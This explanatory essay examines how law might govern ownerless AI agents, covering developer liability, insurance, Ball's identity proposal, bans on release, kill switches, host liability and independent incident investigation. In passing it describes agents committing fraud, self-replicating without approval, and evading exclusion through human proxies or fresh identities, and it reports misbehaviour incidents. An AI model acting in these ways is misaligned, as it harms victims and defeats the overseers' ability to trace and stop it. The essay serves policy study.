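Tornado Cash used smart contracts on Ethereum to hide where money came from, and its developers had given up the power to change some of those contracts. In 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the government could not impose sanctions on these contracts as property, because nobody could own or control them. But in 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges. The prosecutors relied partly on things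 that Storm and his partners had continued to run, such as a website, so a developer who had stopped running any part of the service might be harder to convict.

The greater difficulty is that the person may not be able to pay. Suppose someone expects to earn $100,000 from an agent that has a 5% chance of doing $10 million of harm. If they had to pay for all the harm, their expected cost would be $500,000 and launching would make no sense. But if they own only $200,000, their expected loss is at most 5% of that, or $10,000. If investigators would identify them only half the time, the expected loss falls to $5,000.

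Compulsory insurance would help with this. An insurer covering the full $10 million would charge at least $500,000, so the launch would no longer be profitable. Qu and colleagues consider a version in which the agent itself has a limited legal status, rather like a company's. People could sue it, and it would have to carry insurance or deposit money in advance. They recognise that the people behind the agent could use it to avoid liability. They would therefore let courts seize the agent's funds and also hold liable those who "materially enable or benefit from" it, especially those who left out required safeguards.

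None of this would deter someone who launches an agent anonymously, or who cares more about the experiment than the money. Qu and colleagues expect liability to reduce launches by people who obey the law, but not to prevent the rest. They also point out that an agent's behaviour may change so much over several generations of copies that it becomes hard to trace the harm to anyone. That would be a problem if victims had to prove the original design was faulty, but less of one if the law held people liable simply for launching the agent.

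### Identities for ownerless agents

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable because the abilities they need also make agents useful to businesses, and because nobody can impose good alignment on every AI company in the world. He therefore wants a system for living with them.

Ball argues that a complete ban on ownerless agents would make matters worse. Some of them might do useful, lawful work, but if the law shut them all out, they would have to turn to crime to pay for their computing. He compares this to the way the war on drugs worsened many of the problems of the drug trade.

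Instead, he would give every agent a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. An agent working for someone would be linked to that person, who could then be held responsible for it. An agent without an owner would have its own identity. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could continue to trade.

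People would need identifiers too, but Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, so a social media site could confirm that a user was human without learning who they were. He doesn't think anyone should be able to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA anonymously. He would also bar ownerless agents from some activities in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating construction machinery.

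Ball also considers tying identity to the model. If agents running on one model committed enough crimes, every ownerless agent on that model would lose access to the lawful economy. He expects AI agents to do most AI research within a few years, and thinks this threat would give them a reason to align their successors well. But the proposal would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and it assumes the agents doing the research would care what happened to later models.

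The less an agent can earn from lawful work, the weaker the threat of exclusion. Ball himself expects competition to push agents' earnings from ordinary online jobs down to subsistence level. In the earlier example, an agent had $32 a week left after paying for its computing, or about $1,660 a year. A single $5,000 fraud would bring in about as much as three years of honest work. Exclusion would still be a serious threat if the agent lost the machine it runs on, but that would require hosts to check identities before renting to anyone. An excluded agent could also pay a person to rent machines for it, or start a copy under a new identity if new identities were easy to get.

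Ball admits that the system is nowhere near ready and doubts that the United States could build it. He thinks a new company or charity might do better than the federal government, because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

### Forbidding release

Others would impose limits much earlier. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because there may be no safe way to test them. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, a rule that Spore.fun's agents would have broken.

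Ball's argument about crime is weaker against a ban on *releasing* such agents than against a ban on the agents themselves. A ban on release punishes a person for one deliberate act and doesn't have to stop an existing agent from doing lawful work. Ball thinks that people may one day consider deliberate release a crime. Inevitability isn't a good objection either, because a law that prevented only some releases would still leave hosts and investigators with fewer agents to deal with.

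The two policies could still conflict. If registering an agent revealed who had launched it, anyone who had broken the ban would keep their agent off the register, but if registration were anonymous, the ban would be harder to enforce. A government would have to decide whether it cared more about catching these people or keeping track of their agents.

The law could also let authorities order a shutdown. Reuters (2026) reported in July that American lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Such an order could work against a model running on its developer's machines, but if an agent had no owner, authorities would have to send the order to every host.

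Making hosts liable would give them a reason to cooperate. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores illegal material for a customer is generally not liable until it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. A similar rule for computing could make a host pay for harm an agent did after the host had received a credible warning. This seems fair to ordinary cloud companies, because they can close the account.

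It is harder to apply to the owner of a sealed processor, who can't tell which job to stop. The owner might have to refuse all sealed jobs from anonymous customers, which would also affect people with good reasons for secrecy, such as whistleblowers. Hu and Rong suggest studying whether networks could allow limited intervention without giving any one party control. They regard the lack of such a power in today's networks as a design choice rather than a technical necessity.

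### Who should investigate?

All these rules depend on somebody finding out what happened. METR, which took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants companies to record cases in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones thoroughly. METR had documented 44 incidents at the leading companies by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under its proposal, independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations. They would interview staff, run the models involved, and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

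The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much more limited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes METR's explicit statement that the investigation would not be a full search for root causes. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say no American agency has both the legal authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with outside specialists like METR.

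Their proposal would fix a weakness of voluntary access. A company that invites investigators can limit what they examine, as OpenAI did. A body with legal powers could decide for itself what to examine, and could order the company to preserve the models involved instead of deactivating them.
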